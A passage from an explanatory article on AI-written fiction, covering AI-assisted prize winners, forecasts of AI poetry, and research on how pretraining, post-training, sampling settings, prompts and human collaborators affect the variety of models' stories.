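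AI's role varied widely from story to story. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* collects what is publicly known about each case. For the grand prize winner, AI apparently supplied only the name of a fictional disease. The second story's author said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing". For the third, ChatGPT produced the initial material. The author then corrected confused pronouns and broken logic, changed the title and ending, and added a strand about gene editing.

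AI-assisted stories made up 23 percent of all entries, so four winners drawn at random would include three or more of them only about 4 percent of the time. This is only tentative evidence that AI helped, because the total includes a junior division, where AI use may be rarer, and a writer who asked a chatbot for one name counts as AI-assisted even if they would have won anyway. An AI-assisted story can also be mostly human-written. According to Yu, the first one to win a Hoshi prize, in 2022, was among 101 stories its author made with AI in three weeks. The author had mostly written the winning story, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated.

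A few winners contain much more machine prose. In 2025 a web novel won the grand prize and the readers' prize in a fantasy contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis, and its author said AI had written most of it. The publisher then cancelled the print edition and changed its rules. In 2023 a Chinese story whose title, text and pen name all came from AI won a second prize from judges who didn't know AI had written it. But 17 other stories shared that prize, and 90 of roughly 200 entries won something.

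In other cases the use of AI is only an allegation. Granta stopped publishing the winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize after a 2026 regional winner was accused of using AI. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that the detection software behind the accusation is unreliable and biased against non-standard English. Scroll.in reported in June that the Commonwealth Foundation said it was satisfied the author had used no AI. The story went on to win the overall prize. The winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing denies using AI. LiFO, a Greek magazine, reported that the organisers were investigating, and Yu records no finding as of October 21.

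A Canadian publisher dropped a prize-winning novelist after an outside review reportedly found traces of AI in the metadata of working files, though the publisher didn't know how much AI had contributed. The novelist had denied that a machine wrote any sentence. By contrast, a French plan would honour machine-made novels, which Dancey-Downs criticises in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*.

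If an accusation proved true, it would support the view better than most of the disclosed cases, because literary judges would have chosen a largely machine-written story on its merits. Until someone establishes how these authors worked, their books and stories are not evidence for either side. Even an undisputed win would not show how varied a model's stories are, because a writer can generate a hundred and submit only the one that stands out.

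### Altman's forecast

In October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, how good GPT-6 would be at poetry (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). Altman expected models to reach something like "a real poet's okay poem" but declined to say which version would do it. Cowen thought models would get to 8.8 out of 10 within a few years but might never reach a 10. Altman disagreed: "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care."

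Altman doesn't expect a lasting limit on the quality of AI poems. He thinks people will value them less because no person wrote them, just as chess players care about beating each other even though computers play better. This is close to Chiang's point about the value of context, although unlike Altman, Chiang doubts the machine's ability. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and poets could test whether Altman's forecast about quality has already come true by judging its poems blind.

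Developers train models by scoring poems against rubrics. Cowen suspected that a truly great poem has something no rubric captures, and that more of this training might therefore lead away from it. Altman replied that people who can't write a 10 may still recognise one, and that this might be enough of a signal. The Common Reader's *How long until AI writes a great poem?* answers that recognition comes from critics, ordinary readers and later poets who build on the work, and that Altman's method leaves out the poets. This omission is a serious problem for identifying masterpieces, since influence can take decades to show. A panel of experienced readers could pick out an okay poem in an afternoon, so the omission matters much less there.

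Altman has an interest in optimism, but another forecast he made in the same conversation has held up well. A year before OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results, he said that GPT-5 showed only "tiny glimmers" of new science and that GPT-6 might produce it. Programs could check the mathematical answers, though, and his forecast for poetry depends on finding a substitute for those programs.

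### What a trend can settle

A trend can show that models are improving at fiction, but not where the improvement will stop. Suppose experts gave the 2023 test to a new model and its stories passed 45 percent of the questions, up from Claude's 30. If each later generation also gained 15 points, models would exceed the New Yorker's 85 percent three generations later. If each gain were half the one before, they would never exceed 60. Scores of 30 and 45 would fit both patterns equally well, and so far experts have measured only the 30.

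An improvement in models' creative writing wouldn't by itself show what caused it, because companies change model size, pretraining text and post-training together between releases. A large improvement in 2027 might mean that models only needed more scale, or that a company had paid for good examples of fiction. Only experiments that change one of these factors at a time can show which explanation is right.

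The argument from neglect is weak in one respect, because its defenders can use it to explain away any result. If variety stays flat for another three years, they can say that the laboratories still haven't tried. They could no longer say this if a leading laboratory trained a model for varied and original fiction, with expert readers as judges and a budget like the one for mathematics, and several attempts in a row stalled well short of human writers.

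## At which stage of training variety is lost

The published versions of Olmo 3 let researchers compare one stage of training with the next. The versions are the same size and come from the same pretraining run, so any difference between two of them should come from the stages in between. If the base model writes as variedly as people do, post-training is what makes assistants' fiction so alike. If the base model already writes less variedly than people, the cause must be earlier, and learning by prediction is the obvious candidate.

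### One model at four stages

Li and colleagues made the fullest comparison of this kind. They cut 3,023 short stories published in the New Yorker between 1945 and 2019 at 40, 60, 80 and 90 percent of the way through. Four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo (the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR) continued the story from each cut. Each version wrote five continuations, which the researchers compared with the author's ending. They did the same with 230 stories from Tell Me A Story, a collection that 28 recruited writers produced in workshops, and with 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

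One of their three measures concerns how evenly a story moves between topics. An embedding model turns each sentence into a point, and the distance between the points for two neighbouring sentences is the size of the jump between them. The unevenness of a continuation is

standard deviation of the jumps / average jump

Jumps of 0.9, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.3 have a standard deviation of 0.2 and an average of 1.1, and dividing the first by the second gives a score of 0.18. Four jumps of 1.1 would score zero, although the story would have moved just as far. In one human ending, which scores 0.42, a snorkeller floats in gentle waves and wishes the moment would last, then a bell clangs on the boat and the outing is over. The final version of Olmo's continuation from the same point scores 0.11. It describes a shadow moving along the sand and stays suspenseful throughout.

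To measure emotion, the researchers use a classifier to label each sentence, then count how many express conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust), surprise or curiosity, or no particular emotion. To measure style, they use an embedding model that captures how a sentence is written and largely ignores its subject. They average the sentence embeddings in each continuation and measure how widely the continuations spread around their common centre. The table gives the results for the New Yorker stories.

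| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Shortfall in unevenness | | 8.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity | 41% | 79% | 37% | 22% | 21% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Spread of style across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

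The base model's writing is far more emotional than the human writing, and the finished assistant's is far less emotional than either. SFT and DPO each make a large difference on every measure, while RLVR changes almost nothing. Training also removes so much unevenness that the assistant's prose is no more uneven than human prose with its sentences in random order. Shuffling the sentences of the human endings lowered their unevenness score by 0.023, to about 0.081.

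Only the last row of the table concerns variety as this reference defines it. The other rows describe features within a single story, and a hundred stories could all have an uneven rhythm and still share one plot. Li and colleagues also report how much each version's five continuations of the same opening differ in style, which is closer to variety. The change after SFT was small and its direction unclear, since the variance among the five was 17 percent below the base model's but the average distance between them was 14 percent above. After DPO, both were clearly lower, by 63 and 27 percent. This comparison is between versions of the same model, so it avoids the problem of comparing one model with thousands of authors.

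The assistant also adapts poorly to the style of the story it is continuing. New Yorker authors write very differently from the other two groups, and the distance between the collections reaches 0.61 on the researchers' scale. The final version's continuations of stories from those same collections were at most 0.01 apart.

### Is a third of the loss already there?

The shortfall in unevenness is 8.0 percent at Base and 22.2 percent at the end, so 36 percent of the final loss appears to exist before any post-training. SFT and DPO each add 7.1 points, or roughly another third. Taken at face value, this would mean that both main explanations are partly right, with post-training responsible for about twice as much of the loss as pretraining.

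However, the base model received only the text of the story, while the later versions received it in chat format, with instructions to continue in the same style, finish the story and write about as many words as the author had. The step from Base to SFT therefore changes both the model and the prompt.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the change of format by giving the base model the same instructions as plain text. Its unevenness on the New Yorker stories rose from 0.093 to 0.100, compared with 0.101 for the human endings and 0.079 for the final version. These figures differ slightly from those in the table because the researchers recalculated everything on a matched set of stories. The share of the final loss already present in the base model fell from about a third to about 5 percent. On this measure, the change of format had made post-training look less harmful than it was.

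Other details support this. On Tell Me A Story the base model scored the same as the human authors even without instructions (0.098), and on StoryStar it scored slightly higher (0.113 against 0.110). The final version was well below them on both. Even on the New Yorker stories, the base model fell short mainly near the end:

| Where the story stops | Human | Base | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.083 |
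| 60% | 0.105 | 0.103 | 0.083 |
| 80% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.081 |
| 90% | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.078 |

A base model has no signal that it should finish the story and then stop. Perhaps it continues into other text, as a web page does after a story ends.

Some of the base model's sixfold spread of style is probably incoherence. Its New Yorker continuations averaged 498 words but only 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors. The researchers sampled every version at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and these probably derail a base model more easily than an assistant.

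The instructions had the opposite effect on style. In the recalculated figures, they cut the base model's spread on the New Yorker stories from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human level. The final version was at 0.37 times the human level, so the base model with instructions already had nearly half of the final version's shortfall. The result was similar on Tell Me A Story (0.78 for the base model with instructions and 0.52 for the final version). On StoryStar, the base model with instructions matched the human authors at 1.01, while the final version fell to 0.33.

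It is also unclear whether the result for topic jumps holds outside the Olmo family. The researchers tested three other models on the New Yorker stories, but only before and after post-training as a whole, and without the extra check on instructions.

| Model | Human | Base | Final | Share of the loss present at Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.103 | 0.084 | 0.068 | 54% |
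| Gemma 3 12B | 0.107 | 0.096 | 0.095 | 92% |

If instructions helped these base models as much as they helped Olmo's, the shares would be much smaller. If they didn't, most of the loss in these families would come before post-training. For Olmo, the evidence suggests that post-training caused nearly all the lost unevenness and at least half of the lost range of style. None of this evidence comes from readers, and Li and colleagues don't say whether the flatter stories are worse.

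### How much a human sentence surprises a model

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, avoided the change of format by giving all 28 models only the story's text. They were 11 base models, 12 assistants and 5 "thinking" models, which developers train to reason step by step. Each model read a story from the New Yorker or Tell Me A Story up to some point, then wrote the next sentence in exactly as many tokens as the author had used.

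The same model then scored both sentences for surprise, which is the pretraining penalty, −log p, averaged over a sentence's tokens. Sui calls the difference between the scores of the human's and the model's sentences the uncertainty gap, and for surprise expresses it as a ratio. A ratio of 2 would mean, for example, that the model's tokens typically had a probability of 1/3 and the author's 1/9. The table shows the ratios for the New Yorker stories.

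| | Lowest | Highest | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 2.12 | 2.33 | 2.15 |
| Assistants | 2.07 | 3.90 | 2.99 |
| Thinking models | 2.37 | 3.32 | 2.78 |

Post-training usually widened the gap, but it left the gap almost unchanged for Llama 3.1 8B and slightly narrowed it for Mistral Small. The effect was also smaller in larger models. In the Olmo 2 family, post-training widened the gap by 38 percent at 7 billion parameters and by 8 percent at 32 billion.

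Human sentences were already about twice as surprising to the base models, before post-training, and the ratio hardly changed with model size. This seems to support the view that learning by prediction is to blame, but a high ratio doesn't show that a model's writing lacks variety, because the model may just predict different sentences from the ones the author wrote.

For instance, writers might choose equally among four endings, A to D, while a model chooses among eight, A to H. It picks each of E to H 22.5 percent of the time and each of A to D 2.5 percent of the time. Two of the model's stories share an ending 20.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for two human stories, so the model is more varied. Yet its average surprise is 1.71 at its own endings and 3.69 at the writers' endings, a ratio of 2.16, which is about the same as for the real base models.

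A model that had learned the writers' frequencies perfectly would have a ratio of about 1. The base models' ratios differ from 1, which is evidence that training on prediction left errors, as in the argument about rare sequences, but doesn't show whether those errors make the fiction narrower.

Much of the gap also comes from letting each model score its own writing. Sui had a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, score the sentences of four other assistants alongside the human ones. The ratios for those assistants fell from between 3.2 and 3.9 to between 1.02 and 1.16. Human sentences were still more surprising in every case, though sometimes only slightly.

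Sui puts more weight on another measure, the extent to which the story so far makes the next sentence predictable. For each token, it is

log P(token | story and sentence so far) − log P(token | sentence so far)

averaged over the sentence. If a story has mentioned a lighthouse, the word "lamp" becomes more likely in the next sentence, and this measure records by how much. The models' sentences followed more closely from the story than the authors' did. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the difference was 1.66 for the base model, 1.68 for the assistant and 1.66 for the thinking version, so post-training made no real difference. It widened the gap for the smaller Olmo 3 (from 1.81 to 2.20) and narrowed it for Qwen3 4B (from 1.72 to 1.56).

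This is the best evidence in either study that something is missing before post-training, but it is weak because self-scoring still affects the measure. Subtracting the second term should cancel a model's familiarity with its own writing, yet under the independent scorer the assistants' gaps on the New Yorker stories shrank to between a fifth and a third of their earlier size, though all stayed in the same direction. Sui didn't run this check on any base model, so nobody knows how much of the base models' gap would remain.

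Surprise is a poor guide to creativity, because misprints and sentences from the wrong story are surprising too. In one of Sui's tests, a Llama assistant at a temperature of 1.5 produced incoherent text that was more surprising than the human sentences. When an automatic judge trained on experts' preferences scored the writing, more surprising passages tended to score higher, but the average correlations were only 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for the models'. The square of the larger correlation is about 0.01, so surprise could account for about 1 percent of the differences in quality.

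For the New Yorker authors, the correlation between surprise and quality was 0.02. Sui suggests that their prose is already about as surprising as good prose should be, so a little more or less makes no difference. But the correlation would also be near zero if surprise had nothing to do with quality at that level.

### Random numbers, hiding places and poems

Researchers can't say exactly how varied a set of stories should be, but they can for some simpler tasks. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10, where each answer should come up one time in eleven. They compared two sizes of the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of each, and collected 1,500 numbers from every model.

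The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, a number people also tend to pick. Their answers were further from an even spread than the base models' answers, by a factor of roughly ten or more. The base models also picked 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. Post-training seems to have widened that margin, as a preference for the familiar would.

The same thing happened in a game of hide-and-seek. A model chose one of seven hiding places, and its opponent, who could see the model's probabilities, searched the most likely one. A player who hid completely at random would escape about 86 percent of the time. The larger base model escaped 75.5 percent of the time, the SFT version 53.1 percent and the DPO version 34.9 percent. A version with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning escaped 33.2 percent of the time, so reinforcement learning again made little difference.

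These results are cleaner than those for fiction because the correct spread of answers is known and the base models could do the tasks. But choosing a hiding place involves no plot or prose. The only creative task was a small poetry contest with human judges. Base models wrote the most original poem every time, while the post-trained models' poems were more pleasant. If this also holds for stories, post-training could raise readers' ratings while reducing originality.

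Thennal and Hatzel's comparison of training stages is the closest to ordinary story requests. The small Olmo 3 after SFT was the least self-similar of their ten models. It still scored lowest, at 66.7 percent, when they used GPT-5 as the judge and kept only its most confident verdicts. The versions after DPO and reinforcement learning were more similar to themselves and to each other. Since the judges ignored prose style, preference training seems to narrow plots as well as phrasing.

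The SFT version was still much more self-similar than the human writers. This study can't show whether that loss came from SFT or from pretraining, because it left out the base model, which was incoherent. SFT can reduce variety, as it did in the two 7-billion-parameter families described earlier.

### When only good stories count

An incoherent model's outputs may all differ from one another, but no reader would call pages of gibberish a varied collection of stories. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula and colleagues (2025) therefore counted variety only among outputs that met a minimum standard, and called this measure effective semantic diversity.

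Counting only outputs that met a minimum standard of quality reversed the usual result. Among Llama 3.1 models, the base model looked the most varied when every output counted, but very few of its outputs were good enough. With the minimum standard, models with preference training scored higher for variety in both code and creative writing. In code, they scored higher because they produced many more good outputs, even though those outputs were less varied than the other models' good outputs.

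The 91 plots from the earlier example show how both findings can be true. The lighthouse plot takes up 10 percent of the base model's stories and 53 percent of the assistant's, and the other ninety share the rest equally. Now suppose that only 20 of every 100 stories by the base model are readable, compared with 95 of the assistant's, and that readability doesn't depend on the plot. The expected numbers are:

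| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Readable stories in 100 attempts | 20 | 95 |
| Different plots among them | 17 | 36 |
| Different plots in 20 readable stories | 17 | 10 |

The assistant produces more plots when we count all the readable stories from 100 attempts, but the base model produces more when we count 20 readable stories from each, however many failures a program discards first. Both counts are valid, but to find out at which stage of training a model lost variety, researchers should compare equal numbers of readable stories. Otherwise, a gain in reliability can hide a loss of variety.

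Even that comparison could mislead if readability depends on the plot. A base model might write a familiar plot well but become incoherent when the plot is strange. Its readable stories would then be less varied than its stories as a whole, and its apparent range would be of little use. Whether this happens may be the most important unknown in the dispute as it applies to fiction. If strange plots appear only in failed stories, it would be misleading to say that post-training removed them.

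*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) also found a benefit from post-training. Thennal and Hatzel report that the study scored novelty using short sequences of words that had not appeared before, and found that post-training raised it above the human average. They contrast this with *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2025), which used a similar score but found that professional authors were 66.2 percent ahead of language models and that post-training lowered the models' scores considerably.

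The two studies disagree, but both concern originality of wording, which can occur with almost any amount of variety in plot. A model could describe the lighthouse in fresh words every time. Shypula and colleagues also found that preference training was associated with more varied wording in creative writing. That needn't conflict with the finding that an assistant's plots are alike, since judges of plot ignore the wording.

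### An experiment that could decide

The main thing missing from all these studies is a fair human standard for the base model. Li and colleagues had only one human ending for each opening, so they could measure how much authors differ across stories but not how much they would differ when continuing the same opening. Thennal and Hatzel had two human stories for each prompt but no base model.

A better experiment would adapt the supervised test proposed earlier, with 20 people continuing each of a few hundred unpublished openings. Every version of one model, from Base to the end of post-training, would continue the same openings until it had produced 20 readable stories for each. All versions would receive the same plain-text instructions, and the post-trained ones would repeat the task in chat format to show how much the format matters. The main comparison would sample at temperature 1 without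 excluding unlikely tokens, so that the samples reflect each version's own probabilities.

The main measure would be how often two readable continuations of the same opening share a plot. Readers who didn't know which version of the model wrote each story would decide which were readable, and the researchers would record how many they discarded from each version. People would also compare the plots of some of the discarded stories that had one, to see whether the base model fails more often when the plot is unusual.

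If the base model's readable stories varied as much as the people's did, and the later versions' stories varied less, post-training would be responsible for the loss in that model. The stage at which variety dropped would show whether the loss came from training on example answers or on preferences. If the base model's stories were already more alike than the people's, some of the loss would come from pretraining, and the researchers could calculate what share. They would then need to repeat the test with larger base models from the same family, because a shortfall that didn't shrink with size would be the first direct evidence in fiction that learning by prediction itself reduces variety.

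## Whether sampling settings, prompts and human partners restore variety

Most users can't retrain a model, so they can only change its sampling settings, reword their requests or do some of the writing themselves. Researchers have tested how much variety each approach restores.

### Temperature and top-p

Thennal and Hatzel generated stories with three versions of the small Olmo 3, taken after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They used five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, each combined with four values of top-p, and a small model trained on GPT-5's judgments decided which stories were more similar. With top-p at 0.9, the SFT version's self-similarity fell from 99.2 percent at the lowest temperature to 76.9 percent at the highest. The two versions with preference training hardly changed, and top-p had no consistent effect on any version. Even at the highest temperature, the judge rarely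 found the SFT version's stories closer to a human story than to another model's.

Raising the temperature might not easily restore variety in preference-trained models, because training has sharpened their probabilities. In the earlier example, a model named its keeper Elias with probability 0.6, Mara with 0.3 and Tobias with 0.1. If preference training raised these probabilities to the power of 5 and rescaled them, only a temperature of 5, which takes the fifth root, would undo the change.

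| Chance of "Elias" | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 97% | 60% | 39% |
| After preference training | 100% | 97% | 60% |

Going from 0.2 to 1 makes a large difference in the first row and almost none in the second, much as it did for the Olmo models. The power of 5 is invented, and real training won't sharpen every choice equally.

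A temperature of 5 would be unusable for fiction because it flattens every choice, including those where only one word fits. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.99 and spreads the other 0.01 evenly over 10,000 wrong tokens, the chance of a wrong token is 1 percent at temperature 1, 9 percent at 1.2, 50 percent at 1.5 and 91 percent at 2. A story has hundreds of such choices, so it would become incoherent at temperatures well below those needed to restore the old variety of names. Applying top-p before the temperature would remove the wrong tokens, but at a p of 0.95 it would also remove Mara, since Elias alone has 0.97.

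Experiments also suggest that raising the sampling temperature adds little novelty. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which temperature correlated only weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence.

Thennal and Hatzel did not go above a temperature of 1, so they tested only sampling from a model's own probabilities or from sharper ones. Their test doesn't rule out gains in variety from more sophisticated sampling, such as the gentler correction to an OLMo model's probabilities described earlier.

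### Asking for a different story

A user can also show a model existing stories and ask for a different one. Thennal and Hatzel had the models in a group take turns writing stories for the same prompt. Each model saw all the stories the group had written so far, along with the instruction "Try to make it as different from previous stories as possible." Each model's stories became less alike, but for most models they still resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' stories. Stories by Reddit authors, who were given no such instruction, varied more, and the models' stories stayed much closer to one another than to these human stories.

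One possible reason is that a model changes whatever is easiest to change. If it moves a lighthouse keeper to a space station and renames him, the story looks new but has the same plot.

Experiments with character names show how an instruction can shift repetition from some names to others. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told 20 models to avoid clichéd names, repetition rose in 13 of them, although the average change was too small to distinguish from chance. Giving each model a list of the 20 names it used most and telling it to avoid them worked much better. Across the 19 models that regularly named their characters, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from about 7 percent to under 2 percent.

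But the models then favoured new names. Gemma 3 called 44 characters Hemlock, and Llama 3.3, which had seldom named anyone, called 78 characters Zorvath when given the list. In the English stories, the share of names that appear in a register of real names dropped from 52 to 20 percent. Banning a common setting, such as lighthouses, might likewise lead a model to overuse another, such as clock shops.

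### Asking for several stories at once

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different kind of request, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers at once, each with a stated probability. In their example, the model has standing instructions to sample five responses at random and give the text and probability of each. The user then types "Write a short story about a bear." Six such requests produce 30 stories. A stricter version of the instructions asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

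Zhang and colleagues start from a model so collapsed that it always gives its single most probable answer. Asked for one joke about coffee, it tells the same joke every time. If a user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most probable answer is a list, and few lists in the training text repeat one joke five times. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most probable list comes close to the range the model learned in pretraining. To check this, they asked models to name US states. When asked directly, the models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. The probabilities Claude Sonnet 4 stated, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus.

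Tests of verbalized sampling covered ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In poems, stories and jokes alike, the method made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. Human ratings rose by 25.7 percent. The method recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's variety, and more capable models benefited more. Lowering the probability threshold increased variety further, but asking for too many answers at once made the answers worse.

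In verbalized sampling, asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for as many answers as possible, using short questions that have many correct answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8 percent of the possibilities and verbalized sampling covered 87.2 percent. When the instructions were in the system prompt, the figures were 76.3 and 77.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling had an advantage over plain lists in creative writing, so the probabilities might still help with stories.

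A more serious limit is that the method carries nothing over from one request to the next. If a collapsed model gave everyone the same five stories, two readers who each picked one at random would have the same story one time in five. That is much better than having the same story every time, but still far less variety than a thousand writers would produce.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues saw this happen with names. They had each model write a story with placeholders for the characters, then propose five sets of names with probabilities, and their software drew one set. This cut the chance of a shared name by 89 percent on average. But Qwen 3.5 9B still named between 9 and 12 percent of its characters Elara throughout a run of 209 stories. That share fell only when the software also kept count of the names and penalised common ones. The strictest version of this method reduced the average chance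 of a shared name to 0.4 percent, but used about 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request.

The same approach is much harder to apply to plots. Software can count names and replace one without touching the rest of the story, but it can't replace an ending, such as a brother being forgiven, in the same way. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that varying the names made the stories as a whole only slightly less similar, and they don't claim that the plots became more diverse.

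### Why one test found a remedy and the other didn't

Zhang and colleagues report that a prompt can double variety, whereas Thennal and Hatzel conclude that common remedies barely help. The two teams tested different requests. Thennal and Hatzel asked for one more story in a continuing conversation. Zhang and colleagues also tested a similar request, "Tell another joke about coffee", and it did worse than their own method, verbalized sampling. The results are therefore compatible on the value of simply asking for another story.

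The measures also differ. Zhang and colleagues scored how much a model's texts differed in meaning and compared this with the score for direct requests. The triplet test records only which of two stories is closer to a third. Suppose two model stories are typically 0.1 apart, while a model story and a human one are 0.4 apart. A prompt that raised the distance between model stories to 0.2 would double the variety, but the judge would still choose the model's story as the closer one every time.

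The models also came from different generations, since Thennal and Hatzel's set included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The success with names in 2026 suggests that verbalized sampling still works on newer models, although the models in that test were mostly small. Neither team ran the triplet test on stories from verbalized sampling, which would show whether the method brings plots any closer to the human range.

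### What a bare request leaves out

Some defenders of the models argue that a story comes out empty when the user puts nothing into the request. A person writing a story has memories, a reason for writing and usually some reader in mind, whereas a model given the prompt "write a story" has only those three words. In one of the stories Hamilton and Mimno collected with that prompt, Gemini wrote about a man named Elias who has spent forty years tending a lighthouse that signals to the stars.

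Gwern's *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* tries to measure how much a user contributes to an AI's output. Choosing one of n equally likely options supplies log₂ n bits of information, so picking the best of four results supplies 2. Gwern estimates that a typical AI illustration on a blog, the first result from a prompt of one to three words, contains fewer than 10 bits from its user. For one of his own illustrations, he estimates no more than 65 bits. The text of the prompt supplied up to 20, repeated choices among four images another 20, and earlier ratings that tuned the program to his taste about 13. He thinks this illustration took something like 100 times as much effort as the typical one.

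The essay is about images, but a writer can supply information in the same ways. *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), also by Gwern, describes prompts that make a model generate many ideas, rank them and keep the best. It also describes a style manual that a model extracts from the writer's own work. To create what he calls anti-examples, he asks the model to improve a passage, which makes it sound like a chatbot, and then reverses the edits to show the model what to avoid. He reports that the results had become worth selecting from, but gives no measurements.

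The Intrinsic Perspective's *Bits In, Bits Out* accepts the premise but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that models are tools because they stay shallow without detailed human guidance. Its example is a children's book that Claude wrote on its own, with the moral "You shine by being yourself". The essay also predicted that AI would leave the best work in mathematics largely unchanged, which this autumn's proofs have already contradicted. That error doesn't refute its point about children's books, which, unlike proofs, no program can check.

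The argument that thin prompts give a model too little information is convincing when a user needs something specific, since no model can write the story a user needs for a friend's wedding without knowing about the friend. It is much less convincing as an explanation for the lack of variety, because random sampling also supplies information. A model that picked between two equally likely tokens 500 times would add 500 bits, far more than Gwern put into his picture. "Write a story" lets the model write about anything, so the prompt can't be the reason it writes about lighthouses so often.

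Prompts can still make a large difference to originality, at least on short tasks. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 answers from each model for each wording. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas. The wording accounted for 36 percent of the variation in originality and the choice of model for 41 percent. Another 12 percent came from some wordings affecting some models more than others, and 11 percent from differences among a model's answers to the same wording.

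Telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet, suggesting fields to draw on and warning it against generic ideas all helped. Paraphrasing the prompt, adding spelling mistakes and asking the model to think step by step made almost no difference. The 36 percent therefore depends on which ten prompts the researchers chose, and ten paraphrases would have given a figure near zero. Telling the model to avoid titles and colons left its originality score unchanged but reduced variety, producing more than 100 exact copies of some ideas.

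These prompts changed the instructions but gave the model no material to work with. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked for stories that included five given pictograms. The average similarity between stories was 0.271 with the pictograms and 0.312 without them, and the share of near-duplicates was 38 percent with them and 71 percent without. Even a few required objects seem to keep a model away from its most common story, though the stories remain alike in other ways.

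### Where a person helps most

In early research on human partners, the person wrote and the model supplied ideas. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found that readers judged individual stories more creative when the writers received ideas from AI, but that these ideas also made different writers' stories more alike. When many people take suggestions from one source, their writing picks up the same patterns.

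In October 2026, Li, Hu and colleagues reversed the arrangement and put one human role into a process otherwise run by AI. Each story went through six stages: planning, drafting, reviewing, revising, and a second round of reviewing and revising. At every stage, a new contributor saw the prompt and the previous contributor's work. People did every stage in one condition, and GPT-4 Turbo did every stage in another. In the remaining four, people did only the planning, drafting, reviewing or revising, and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest.

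The experiment used four prompts and about 24 chains per condition. After removing 40 stories, mostly because of suspected AI use, the researchers had 427 stories with contributions from 333 people. Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written them. The researchers measured variety as 1 minus the average embedding similarity between stories that answered the same prompt under the same condition.

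The all-AI stories scored 5.10 for creativity and the all-human ones 4.35, but the human stories were far more varied, at 0.53 against 0.19. For one prompt, two separate AI chains wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious machine as a replacement for his lost daughter, while one human chain wrote about an AI experiencing its first moments of awareness and another about scientists who fear that an AI will wake.

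Adding people at a single stage had very different effects depending on the stage:

| Stage done by people | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Drafting | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Human planning closed about half the gap in variety between the all-AI and all-human stories, and readers' ratings stayed near the all-AI level. Human revision restored a little more variety than planning did, but the resulting stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four, 4.54. Human reviewing had almost no effect on variety, apparently because the model made little use of the comments.

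The order of work helps explain these results. Drafts that people wrote from an AI plan were at first about as varied as drafts that AI wrote from a human plan, but the later AI stages removed more variety from the human drafts. The researchers had another model label the changes in the all-AI and all-human chains. By its labels, GPT-4 Turbo mostly paraphrased and elaborated, while people more often deleted or transformed parts of the story. A model that mainly rewords its input will tend to keep a strange premise but make the prose more conventional.

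A human plan is also a rich prompt. Each plan had to contain at least 60 words and came from a different person, so this condition comes closest to testing the argument from thin prompts. By this measure, using human plans removes about half of the shortfall in variety. The rest must come from the later stages, where the model still does all the writing. If one person had planned all 24 stories, the gain would probably have been smaller.

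Some of the measured variety may not be worth having. One person abandoned the prompt and wrote about a young man asleep on a bench. Straying from the subject increases the measured distance between stories, as does changing the wording. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, and a temperature of 0.5 and a fixed random seed made it more repetitive than it needed to be. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1 and changed the seed each time, the all-AI stories became more varied but were still less varied than the all-human ones in every round. Giving each copy of the model a different persona had the same result.

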